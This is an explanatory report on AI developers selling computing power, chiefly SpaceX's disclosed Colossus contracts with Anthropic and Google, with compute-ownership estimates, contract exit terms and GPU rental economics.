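# AI developers that sell computing power: effects on frontier labs, competition and oversight

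## What is sold and who sells it

Some companies that train their own AI models also sell computing power to outsiders, including a few direct rivals. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026 and now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose Claude and Gemini models compete with xAI's Grok. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells businesses reserved capacity on its own models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent the second half of 2026 considering whether to rent out chips as well. Cloud companies have rented out computers for about two decades, but it is new for a company to rent out chips it bought to train its own models.

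A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. For weeks or months, the developer feeds text, images and code through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model, which answers a user's question one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word, and sellers usually bill by the token.

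Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI chips are processors that do many of these multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. One chip cannot train a large model, so operators link thousands of them into a cluster with very fast connections. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A training run of that size needs the chips close together and working in step. Inference requests are separate, so an operator can spread them over many sites, but it needs enough capacity to meet customer demand at any given hour.

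Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. People measure it in chips, operations, or the electricity a data centre can draw, and usually price it by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one AI chip for one hour. A frontier lab is a company or company division that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

### Forms of sale

A seller can supply little more than a building, or it can control everything, including the model, and send customers the model's answers. The table starts with the form that gives the seller the least control.

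| What the customer buys | Who runs the software | Who holds the model weights | Who can see the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leased data centre | The customer, on chips it installs | The customer | The customer |
| Bare machines | The customer, from the operating system up | The customer, on the seller's hardware | The customer; the seller only by getting into its own machines |
| A managed cloud | The seller runs the system that allots machines and storage; the customer runs its models | The customer, in the seller's storage | The customer; the seller's systems handle the data, within limits that contract and encryption set |
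| Reserved capacity on a model | The seller | The seller | Both |
| Pay-per-use model access | The seller | The seller | Both |

In an ordinary data-centre lease, the landlord provides the building, electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. Press reports also speak of leasing a data centre when a lab takes over a whole site where the seller has already installed the chips. Anthropic has done this at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is also the only or main user of an Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, that held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. In both places the landlord owns the chips as well as the building, so these deals are closer to renting bare machines on a very large scale.

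A customer that rents bare machines installs its own operating system and all the software that runs on it. In a managed cloud, the seller also runs software that assigns jobs to machines, works around the ones that fail, stores data and checks log-ins, but the customer still brings its own model and code. Both are raw compute, meaning machines on which customers run what they like. In both cases, the model's weights are on someone else's hardware, but the customer decides which programs may load them.

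Model access is a different product. The customer sends text through an interface and gets text back. The seller's software has to process both, so the seller is technically able to read them, but the contract determines what it may do with them. The customer never holds the model's weights. Customers can pay by the token or reserve capacity for years ahead, and this choice affects only the price and the certainty of supply.

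A company can sell access to a model it did not make. Amazon's Bedrock service offers other developers' models on Amazon's machines, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude. Epoch AI points out that the developer may lack operational control of the chips in such arrangements, and so be unable to switch them to research when it wants to. Costs and revenue are also split differently from one developer to another. Anthropic pays for the chips behind these services, books all the revenue and passes a share to the cloud company. When Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, OpenAI did not pay for the chips and took 20% of the revenue. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it takes nothing from those sales.

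### Kinds of seller

Three kinds of company sell compute to frontier labs. The largest are the hyperscalers, which are very large general cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They have a direct interest in which AI developers succeed. Google owns Google DeepMind and a stake in Anthropic, Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, though Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale.

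Neoclouds are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best known, and others include Nebius and IREN. They have no frontier model to favour, but they depend on a few customers. CoreWeave's two biggest accounted for 45% and 20% of its roughly $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI believes they are Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave had sold nearly all its capacity, with orders running into 2027, according to *Google晶片版圖再下一城！Meta傳接近敲定數百億美元租約 包下TPU大單*, a Taiwanese news report published by 聯合新聞網 in December 2026. The same report described investors' worries about the neoclouds' debts and how long their chips would keep their value.

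The remaining kind of seller is the AI developer that started selling computing power, and SpaceX is the clearest case. Unlike a neocloud, which buys chips to rent them out, SpaceX already had a use for its chips in training and running Grok. Every chip it rents to Anthropic is one its own researchers can't use.

The categories of seller overlap. The term developer-seller covers any compute seller that also trains frontier models, so it includes both SpaceX and Google, although Google had a cloud business long before it had Gemini. Google is also SpaceX's customer. In May 2026 it set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, Crux AI, which resembles a neocloud but rents out Google's TPUs and is led by a former Google executive. Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, gives Blackstone's initial commitment as $5 billion and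 the first capacity as 500 megawatts, due in 2027.

### How AI developers became sellers

OpenAI talked about the idea first. In August 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg that selling infrastructure to others could later become a business for OpenAI, though the company was not actively pursuing it. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI was looking at ways to sell compute more directly to companies and people, and that the world would need a lot of "AI cloud".

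OpenAI owns hardly any compute. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. To sell raw compute, OpenAI would have to sublet machines it rents, if its suppliers allowed that, or build its own.

OpenAI did release a product in May 2026, Guaranteed Capacity, that avoids the problem. A business commits to a level of annual spending for one, two or three years, and OpenAI commits to having capacity ready for it. Eligible companies can request more than a billion tokens a minute, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*. Using a billion tokens a minute around the clock would come to about 1.4 trillion a day. Quartz (2026) reports that the discount grows with the length of the commitment, while AI News reports that it grows with annual spending, and both could be true.

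Guaranteed Capacity customers reserve output from OpenAI's models, which they can use across OpenAI's products. OpenAI describes this as access to compute, which is loosely accurate, but customers cannot choose the chips, load their own models or train a rival to ChatGPT. They also don't gain directly when OpenAI makes its chips more efficient. A company that rents chips and learns to get twice as many tokens from them keeps the benefit. When OpenAI does this, it can serve its Guaranteed Capacity customers with half the chips, and it keeps the saving as long as the price per token stays the same.

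SpaceX instead sold raw compute. It signed a deal with Anthropic in May 2026 worth $1.25 billion a month and one with Google in June worth $920 million a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. OpenAI was the first AI developer to announce an interest in the business, but SpaceX began selling on a large scale sooner because it had a very large cluster of its own, which OpenAI lacked.

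Bloomberg reported on 1 July 2026 that Meta was also planning a cloud business, and Meta's shares rose 8.8% that day. *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power*, the story as carried by the Straits Times, describes two options under consideration. Meta could host AI models, including its own Muse Spark, and charge developers to use them, much as Amazon does with Bedrock. Or it could sell "raw" capacity, as CoreWeave does. The work was part of Meta Compute, an internal programme for building and running the company's AI infrastructure. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, reported on 9 July that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had confirmed the company was exploring selling compute.

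Meta already had a possible first customer in Anthropic. Rooprai and Wang (2026), in *Meta could become Anthropic's landlord in $10-billion deal*, cited a source who said that in June Anthropic had proposed a lease worth up to $10 billion over two years, with monthly payments and a right for either company to leave early. The talks were at an early stage and had grown complicated because Meta had no business that sold computing power. Besides machines, a cloud company has a platform that customers can log in to, a sales force and support staff.

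Meta has since launched access to its models rather than computing power. On 28 September it announced the Meta Enterprise Platform under Chirantan Desai, whom it hired from the database company MongoDB. In its launch statement, Meta (2026) listed the first products as the Muse agent, the Meta Business Agent, the Muse API (an interface through which other companies' programs can call the model) and the programming tool Muse Code. It listed large-scale infrastructure among its strengths but not among the products for sale. Bell (2026), in *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending*, noted that Meta had not yet announced specific plans to lease out data-centre capacity. Estrada (2026), in *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*, reported that Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors in October that the enterprise business would "develop over multiple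 years". Li spoke of income from subscriptions, messaging and usage-based APIs.

In December, Infobae, again citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reported that Meta was close to renting about 375 megawatts of Google's TPUs from Crux AI, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Meta was also negotiating a separate contract with Google Cloud, perhaps of similar size. It had signed neither deal, and was still only exploring the sale of its own surplus computing power. The Decoder had interpreted the July plan as a sign that building better in-house models was no longer reason enough for Meta to use all the hardware it had bought. The December talks make that interpretation harder to sustain, because a company close to taking three-quarters of Crux AI's planned 2027 capacity does not appear to have chips to spare. Meta might still have a surplus of some kinds of chip, or in some years.

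### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Public figures on this are poor, and the most careful estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's theoretical 8-bit performance by that of Nvidia's H100. The estimates below are for the end of 2025. The first four come from Epoch AI's September 2026 documentation, and the one for xAI comes from its May 2026 essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, which gives a rough range and no formal interval.

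| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud partners', chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud partners', mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's |
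| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | – | Mostly its own |

These numbers are not equally reliable. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI gets nearly the same answer from a second calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending. Anthropic's figure starts from a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of its own. Press reports, however, put Anthropic's cloud spending for 2025 at only 42% of OpenAI's. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is estimating how much of the parent company's fleet goes to the lab rather than to uses such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab uses between a third and four-fifths of the company's working chips, and calls its reasoning there "vibe-sy".

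Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and Meta owned about 2.3 million, though not all of these were running yet. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud division, which includes business use of Gemini. Combined with Epoch AI's middle estimates for the rest, this suggests that about 1.1 million of Google's running H100-equivalents were serving outside customers or running other developers' models, which is more than xAI's entire supply. By this measure, Google is by far the biggest AI developer that sells computing power, even though SpaceX's contracts made the news.

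Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's May essay estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two, and concludes that the five labs together probably used less than half of those. The table's figures add up to about 6.2 million, which is 38% of the larger estimate but just over half of the smaller one, so the conclusion depends a good deal on the shorter installation time. Much of the remainder went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, openly published models, and AI for pictures, sound, biology and robotics.

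The labs' share of the world's computing power is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In its May essay, Epoch AI works through a deliberately naive case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and keep outgrowing the world's stock at that rate. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI does not treat this as a forecast, since chip production or money could run short first. The two companies would have to find most of the extra capacity on machines owned by others. Anthropic has already found some at Colossus 1, which holds around 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what SpaceX's two Memphis data centres contained at the end of 2025.

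## The SpaceX contracts with Anthropic and Google

Outsiders know about SpaceX and Anthropic's contracts mainly because both companies offered shares to the public in 2026. Before doing so in the United States, a company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The company uses the form to describe its business, large commitments and risks. SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May and Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. Each filing contains that company's own summary of the deal for investors, and the companies changed the deal between the two filings.

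### Anthropic's terms in June

Under the deal Anthropic announced on 6 May, it was to get all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, by the end of that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. Anthropic did not give the price, length or exit terms, which SpaceX disclosed two weeks later in its S-1. By then the deal had grown. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, wrote the same day that Anthropic would also use GB200 chips, a newer Nvidia model, at the larger Colossus II site during June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

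SpaceX gave a fuller description on 3 June, in a single paragraph of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It would provide about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across the two sites, along with ordinary processors, storage and networking. Colossus 1 accounts for at least 220,000 of the GPUs, a mix of H100, H200 and GB200 models according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. That leaves about 100,000 at Colossus II.

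Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. SpaceX did not disclose the lower fee. Three years at the full rate comes to about $45 billion, the figure in most headlines. The monthly fee is fixed regardless of how many jobs Anthropic runs. This suggests a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it.

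After an initial three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would keep the ownership and intellectual property rights in its content, models and related data. The same filing describes an April 2026 agreement that tied SpaceX more closely to another customer, Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. SpaceX supplied Anysphere with GPUs, expected to use Cursor's data on how programmers work to improve Grok, and took an option to buy the company for $60 billion, which it later exercised.

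### The dispute over length

At the end of May, Musk wrote on X that the Anthropic deal was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice required from either side. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he added, explaining that SpaceX might need the compute back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as a retreat from the three-year deal in the S-1, and calculated that six months would bring SpaceX at most $7.5 billion.

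The two accounts could both be accurate if Musk was describing the shortest possible lease and the S-1 the longest. Under the June terms, neither company could give notice for three months, and the lease would end 90 days after notice, so it would last at least about 180 days. If neither gave notice, it would run until May 2029. This explanation assumes that Musk counted the notice period as part of the 180 days.

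Readers could not have worked this out from the original S-1. The passage Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May includes the 90-day notice but not the initial period or the number of chips. SpaceX had added both by 3 June, within a week of Musk's posts.

Musk went further in June, writing that the deal might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. A contract with a fixed price until 2029 would not normally need renewing. But once either side can leave at 90 days' notice, either can threaten to leave unless the price changes, so in practice the price is fixed for only about three months ahead.

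### SpaceX's answer to the SEC

The exit clause also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. On 29 May the SEC's staff asked whether the company had considered filing the Anthropic agreements as exhibits, which would have made their text public. Under SEC rules, a company need not file a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless it falls into one of four categories, one of which is contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent".

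*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, quotes the reply SpaceX's lawyers sent on 1 June. SpaceX gave two reasons why it was not substantially dependent on Anthropic. First, if the agreements ended, it could easily provide the capacity to other customers, because frontier computing power was in short supply, or use it for its own models. Second, either side could end the agreements at 90 days' notice without penalty.

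An obvious objection is that the contract is very large for SpaceX. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, compares the roughly $15 billion a year it brings in with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. But SpaceX's argument was that it could easily replace the customer, and it could lose even one this large without much harm as long as enough others were waiting for capacity. The argument from the exit clause became weaker during the summer, when the two companies agreed to a longer period in which neither could leave.

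Deep Quarry, a newsletter on SEC correspondence, found that the SEC's review of SpaceX was, by several measures, more extensive than its review of a typical share offering. SpaceX still did not file the contracts, and none of its filings from after the June prospectus to the end of October mentioned Anthropic by name.

### The larger agreements of October

By autumn the deal had more than doubled. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's S-1 that put the maximum spending at $84.5 billion, a figure that IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) repeated. The S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October gave a maximum of $120.5 billion. It described several agreements, signed and amended between May and October, with terms extending into 2029. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December 2026, and expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion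 a month from then on. Anthropic did not disclose the fees for the months before December, which are different.

Accounts of the filing mention Nvidia GPUs but don't give a number. $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs at the June price per chip, or about 370,000 at the price Google pays. IT之家 reported that Musk planned to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus II by the end of the year, so SpaceX could in principle supply even 800,000, though that would leave Grok with a minority of the company's chips.

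The end date is also less certain than it was in June. Cape Fear Advisors tested whether the $120.5 billion maximum fits a contract that ends in May 2029. If Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and between the June rate and that full rate in the months before, it reaches the maximum between late July and early December 2029. A contract ending in May would leave between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion unspent. Either the companies moved the end date back, or the maximum includes room for further purchases.

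The exit terms matter more than the maximum in judging what Anthropic has committed to. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX can cancel until the initial periods end, in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' notice, as before. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts the earliest exits in late April and late June, while Cape Fear Advisors puts them in early April and at the end of May. The dates differ because Anthropic gave only the months, and Infobae counted 90 days from the end of each month while Cape Fear Advisors counted from the beginning.

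If one of the companies gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would owe roughly $12 billion to $22 billion from December 2026 onwards. The sum depends on those dates and on how the monthly fee is divided between the agreements. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of $120.5 billion. Most of Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot be ended this way.

Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November contained the same SpaceX terms. According to a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts that circulated on X a day later, the SpaceX contract would not run beyond mid-2027. Infobae noted that neither company had confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. The rumour is plausible because the contract allows an exit in mid-2027, but no one has reported that notice was given. Anthropic's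 *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, and the company's shares began trading two days later. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, published after trading began, gave the January and March dates unchanged.

### Google's terms

SpaceX disclosed its agreement with Google on 5 June, a week before SpaceX shares began trading. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs with processors, memory and other components, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Google paid a reduced fee while the capacity built up through September. The full fee comes to about $30.4 billion over 33 months. Google's full monthly fee per chip is a little over twice what Anthropic agreed to pay in June.

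The New York Times has given a lower figure of about $800 million a month, which may be an average over the whole contract. Spreading $30.4 billion over the 37 months from June 2026 to June 2029, with almost nothing counted for the ramp-up, gives about $820 million a month. This explanation is a guess, and SpaceX's own figure of $920 million is safer to use for the full monthly fee.

Google could terminate its contract if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). SpaceX's summary of the Anthropic deal includes no such protection. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, adds that SpaceX had a further month's grace, and that Google could instead accept fewer chips and pay proportionately less. SpaceX probably met the deadline or came close, since press reports at the end of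 October still gave the full fee, though they may have repeated the June figure.

Either company can end the Google contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Google is therefore committed to only six months at the full fee, from October to about the end of March, or roughly $5.5 billion. Google called the deal a short-term bridge while demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, exceeded its own computing capacity. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported on 28 November that Musk said Google was asking for more, but SpaceX has not filed new terms since June.

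| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | Not given | About 110,000 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Full fee starts | July 2026 | December 2026 (expected) | October 2026 |
| Latest end | May 2029 | During 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total if it runs to the end | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | About $30.4 billion |
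| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 | After 31 December 2026 |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | April to June 2027 | About the end of March 2027 |

### How far each side depends on the other

SpaceX reported on 22 October that one client, which it called Customer B, had supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, or about $5.03 billion ($1.68 billion a month). The client's share had been 19.5% in the second quarter. A week later Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic, citing one unnamed person. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic has overtaken the US government, which had been SpaceX's largest source of income for years.

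One anonymous source is weak evidence that Customer B is Anthropic, but the figures are consistent with it. Customer B's monthly average of $1.68 billion lies between Anthropic's June rate and its full October rate, as expected during a ramp-up. Google can't be Customer B, because even its full fee would be only $2.76 billion a quarter. Anthropic had about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That almost equals Customer B's total for the quarter, although some of Anthropic's $5 billion may have gone to other suppliers.

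SpaceX's reliance on the two AI companies is about to increase. At full rates, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If the rest of SpaceX's business stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would account for around 45% of revenue in early 2027, and Anthropic and Google together for more than half. By then, both could be weeks away from leaving. Growth in the satellite and launch businesses or new customers for the chips would lower the two companies' shares of revenue.

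Anthropic depends on SpaceX in a different way, for computing power to serve its customers. When it announced the deal in May, Anthropic doubled the usage limits of its programming tool, Claude Code, and let developers send more requests to its most powerful models. Brown said the capacity would go mainly to inference for Claude's subscribers, so losing it would affect paying customers before it affected research. If Anthropic was Customer B, its spending at SpaceX equaled about 30% of its third-quarter revenue, which was $17 billion. The full fee would have been more than half of that revenue, though revenue was rising fast, from $11.6 billion the quarter before.

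While frontier computing power is scarce, ending the contract would hurt Anthropic more than SpaceX. SpaceX told the SEC that the scarcity would make it easy to find new tenants, but it would also make it hard for Anthropic to find hundreds of thousands of GPUs elsewhere in 90 days. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic would have the advantage, and SpaceX would have to fill two very large data centres at lower prices.

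### What the public record leaves out

The public summaries deal mostly with money and dates, and SpaceX's paragraph on Anthropic doesn't cover whose computing would take priority in a shortage. Anthropic's chips at Colossus II are on the same site where SpaceX was training Grok 5, so if the site lost part of its power or cooling, someone would have to decide whose machines to switch off first. SpaceX wrote only that it had enough capacity for its own models and its obligations to Anthropic. It did not state a guaranteed level of uptime or how Anthropic would be compensated for an outage.

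SpaceX also wrote that the arrangement lets it move capacity back to its own projects if needed. It did not say whether this requires the usual 90 days' notice or if it has a separate right to take back some of the machines sooner.

Under the ownership clause, Anthropic owns its models and data wherever they are stored. But SpaceX did not describe what its staff may look at, what records they may keep of the work on the machines, or how soon Anthropic must be told of a break-in. It also did not describe how the companies would erase Claude's weights from the storage when the lease ends. SpaceX's paragraph does not mention an audit right, which would let Anthropic send someone to check such things.

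Most cloud contracts include an acceptable-use policy, which lists what the customer may not do with the machines, and let the seller suspend a customer who breaks it. SpaceX mentioned no such policy in its summary. If one exists, SpaceX may be able to cut off Anthropic's service much faster than the 90-day clause suggests. Otherwise, it may have little contractual power to stop a dangerous use of its chips before the notice period ends.

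## When renting out chips pays better than using them

In any given hour, a developer that owns an AI chip can use it, rent it out or leave it idle. Renting is the best choice when the rent, minus the cost of serving the customer, exceeds the value of what the developer would earn or learn by using the chip itself. If a chip rents for $5 an hour and serving the customer costs 50 cents an hour, the developer should rent it out unless its own use is worth more than $4.50 an hour.

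A developer can easily find out what rent its chips would earn, but it often can't be sure what its own use of them is worth. It can measure the hourly revenue from chips that answer paying users' questions. Chips that run experiments bring in nothing today, and most experiments produce nothing useful, so the developer has to guess how much the few successful ones will add to a later model. It should also compare the rent with the value of its least valuable job, since that is the one it would drop. A lab can therefore value research highly and still rent out many of its chips. Renting to a direct rival is also risky, because the rival may use the chips to win over the developer's customers.

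The price the developer paid for the chip doesn't affect this choice, because it has spent the money either way. The price matters when the developer is deciding whether to buy more chips to rent out.

The right to take a chip back is also worth money. Suppose a developer rents out a chip at $5 an hour and sees a one-in-four chance that using it for its own research will be worth $12 an hour next year. If it can take the chip back, it gains $7 an hour in that case, or $1.75 on average. A $4 lease that it can end is therefore better for it than a fixed lease at $5. SpaceX gave this reason in its S-1, quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), writing that the structure of the deal lets it "monetize unused compute capacity" and still move the capacity to its own projects later. But Anthropic and Google can also leave on 90 days' notice, and they are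 most likely to do so when rents have fallen and SpaceX least wants the chips back.

Developers end up with spare chips partly because they add data centre capacity in large blocks. A developer has to secure a site, power, cooling and chips before it knows how many people will use its next model. xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus II in March 2025, and the site went from nothing to 200 megawatts in six months, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. That is enough for nearly 150,000 GPUs if each needs as much power as a chip in Colossus 1. The number of Grok users did not grow in such large steps, and it fell in early 2026.

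Smaller companies have had the same trouble. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites GPU rental brokers who believe some AI start-ups committed to more servers than they now need. These start-ups rent the servers themselves, so they have to keep paying for any they can't sublet.

### The price of a GPU-hour

Assuming an average month of 730 hours, Anthropic's original fee of $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs works out to about $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google's fee of $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs works out to about $11.46 per GPU-hour.

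Google's figure is close to a true price per chip, because the contract tied any cut in the fee to the number of missing chips, according to Virginia Business. Anthropic's figure is an average across two sites and at least three chip models.

The age of the chips probably explains much of the price gap. The GPUs at Colossus 1 have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the other 100,000 or so GPUs, at Colossus II, are GB200s, and one GB200 does the work of two and a half H100s, then Anthropic rented about 550,000 H100-equivalents at $3.11 an hour each. SpaceX has not said which chips Google gets. If they are all GB200s or similar, Google pays $4.58 per H100-equivalent hour. Google would then be paying about 50% more than Anthropic for the same computing power, although it pays more than twice as much per GPU.

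Differences in the equipment that comes with the chips probably explain less. Google's fee covers GPUs and "CPUs, memory, and other related components," according to the filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). Anthropic's fee also covers CPUs, storage and networking. One customer may get more of these than the other, but SpaceX gave no quantities.

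Anthropic and Google signed only a month apart, so a general rise in rents is unlikely to have doubled the price. But SpaceX was better able to hold out for a high price by June. In May it had a large, half-used data centre and no big tenant, and it was about to sell shares to the public. By June Anthropic had taken Colossus 1, and Google wanted chips that SpaceX could more easily have used for Grok.

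SpaceX may have charged Google and Anthropic the same price for the same type of chip. At Google's rate, Anthropic's 100,000 GPUs at Colossus II would account for about $836 million of its monthly fee. That would leave $414 million for the 225,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, or $2.52 per GPU-hour. This would be an ordinary price for older chips, since H100s rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour during much of 2025.

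Market rents are only a rough guide here, because nobody posts a price for 100,000 linked chips. The direction of rents is clearer. *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026), by the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, reported in October that SpaceX expected rents to keep rising while it added capacity in 2027.

### A break-even example

Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that a gigawatt of data centre costs $30 billion to $50 billion to build. Colossus 1 has a little under 1.4 kilowatts of capacity per GPU, which implies a cost of about $41,000 to $68,000 per GPU, including its share of the building, cooling and network. The example below uses $50,000. For illustration, it also assumes that the chip lasts five years (43,800 hours), that tenants pay for 90% of those hours, and that running it costs 50 cents an hour, including 11 cents for electricity.

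The break-even rent is a chip's total cost per hour divided by the share of hours it is rented. The purchase price, spread over the hours of the chip's life, comes to $1.14 an hour, and running costs add $0.50, for a total of $1.64. If the chip is rented 90% of the time, the break-even rent is $1.82 an hour. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even rent per GPU-hour |
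|---|---|
| Base case | $1.82 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $1.95 |
| The chip costs $80,000 | $2.58 |
| Rents halve after two years | $2.61 for the first two years, then $1.30 |
| The chip lasts three years | $2.67 |
| Tenants pay for 60% of the hours | $2.74 |

Electricity is a minor expense compared with the other costs. The owner's main risks are that the chip sits idle, goes out of date or competes with much better chips before it has earned back its purchase price. Borrowing costs would raise every figure. Interest at 10% on the full purchase price would add about 60 cents an hour in the first year.

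A fall in rents can turn a profitable investment into a loss. At a steady $2.50 an hour, the chip in the base case makes about $27,000 in profit over its life. If the rent drops to $1.25 after two years, the owner loses about $3,000.

At the full price Anthropic agreed to in May, SpaceX is much better protected against falling rents. The monthly fee is fixed, so at $5.27 an hour the chip pays for itself in a little over 14 months, and a collapse in rents after two years would come too late to cause a loss. A collapse after six months would be more serious, because SpaceX would have recovered only about $21,000 of the $50,000 by then. If Anthropic left and the next tenant paid $2 an hour, recovering the rest would take another two and a half years. The exit dates in the contract therefore matter as much to SpaceX as the monthly fee.

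Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a far shorter payback period, of less than a month, but its cost figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, which are most of the cost of an AI data centre. The figure comes from an earlier draft of the S-1, in which SpaceX put the cost of its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. Hargreaves Lansdown's range is equivalent to $30 million to $50 million per megawatt, at least eleven times as much. Morningstar calls the draft figure about a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of around $11 million per megawatt, also too low to include chips. On Hargreaves Lansdown's range, the full fee agreed in May would repay the cost of Anthropic's chips and their buildings in about 11 to 18 months, before running costs.

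### Empty chips and slow chips

SpaceX had already paid for Colossus 1, so the question in May 2026 was how valuable the site was for Grok. Two measurements help answer this, but press reports often confuse them. One is occupancy, the share of chips running a job. The other is the percentage of its peak speed that a busy chip reaches.

Less than half of Colossus's computing capacity was in use during 2025, according to a New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). The figure appears to be the share of chips that were running jobs, though the summary doesn't explain how it was measured. Renting out idle chips doesn't reduce the owner's research, so if the figure is right, SpaceX could have rented out half the site without stopping any jobs.

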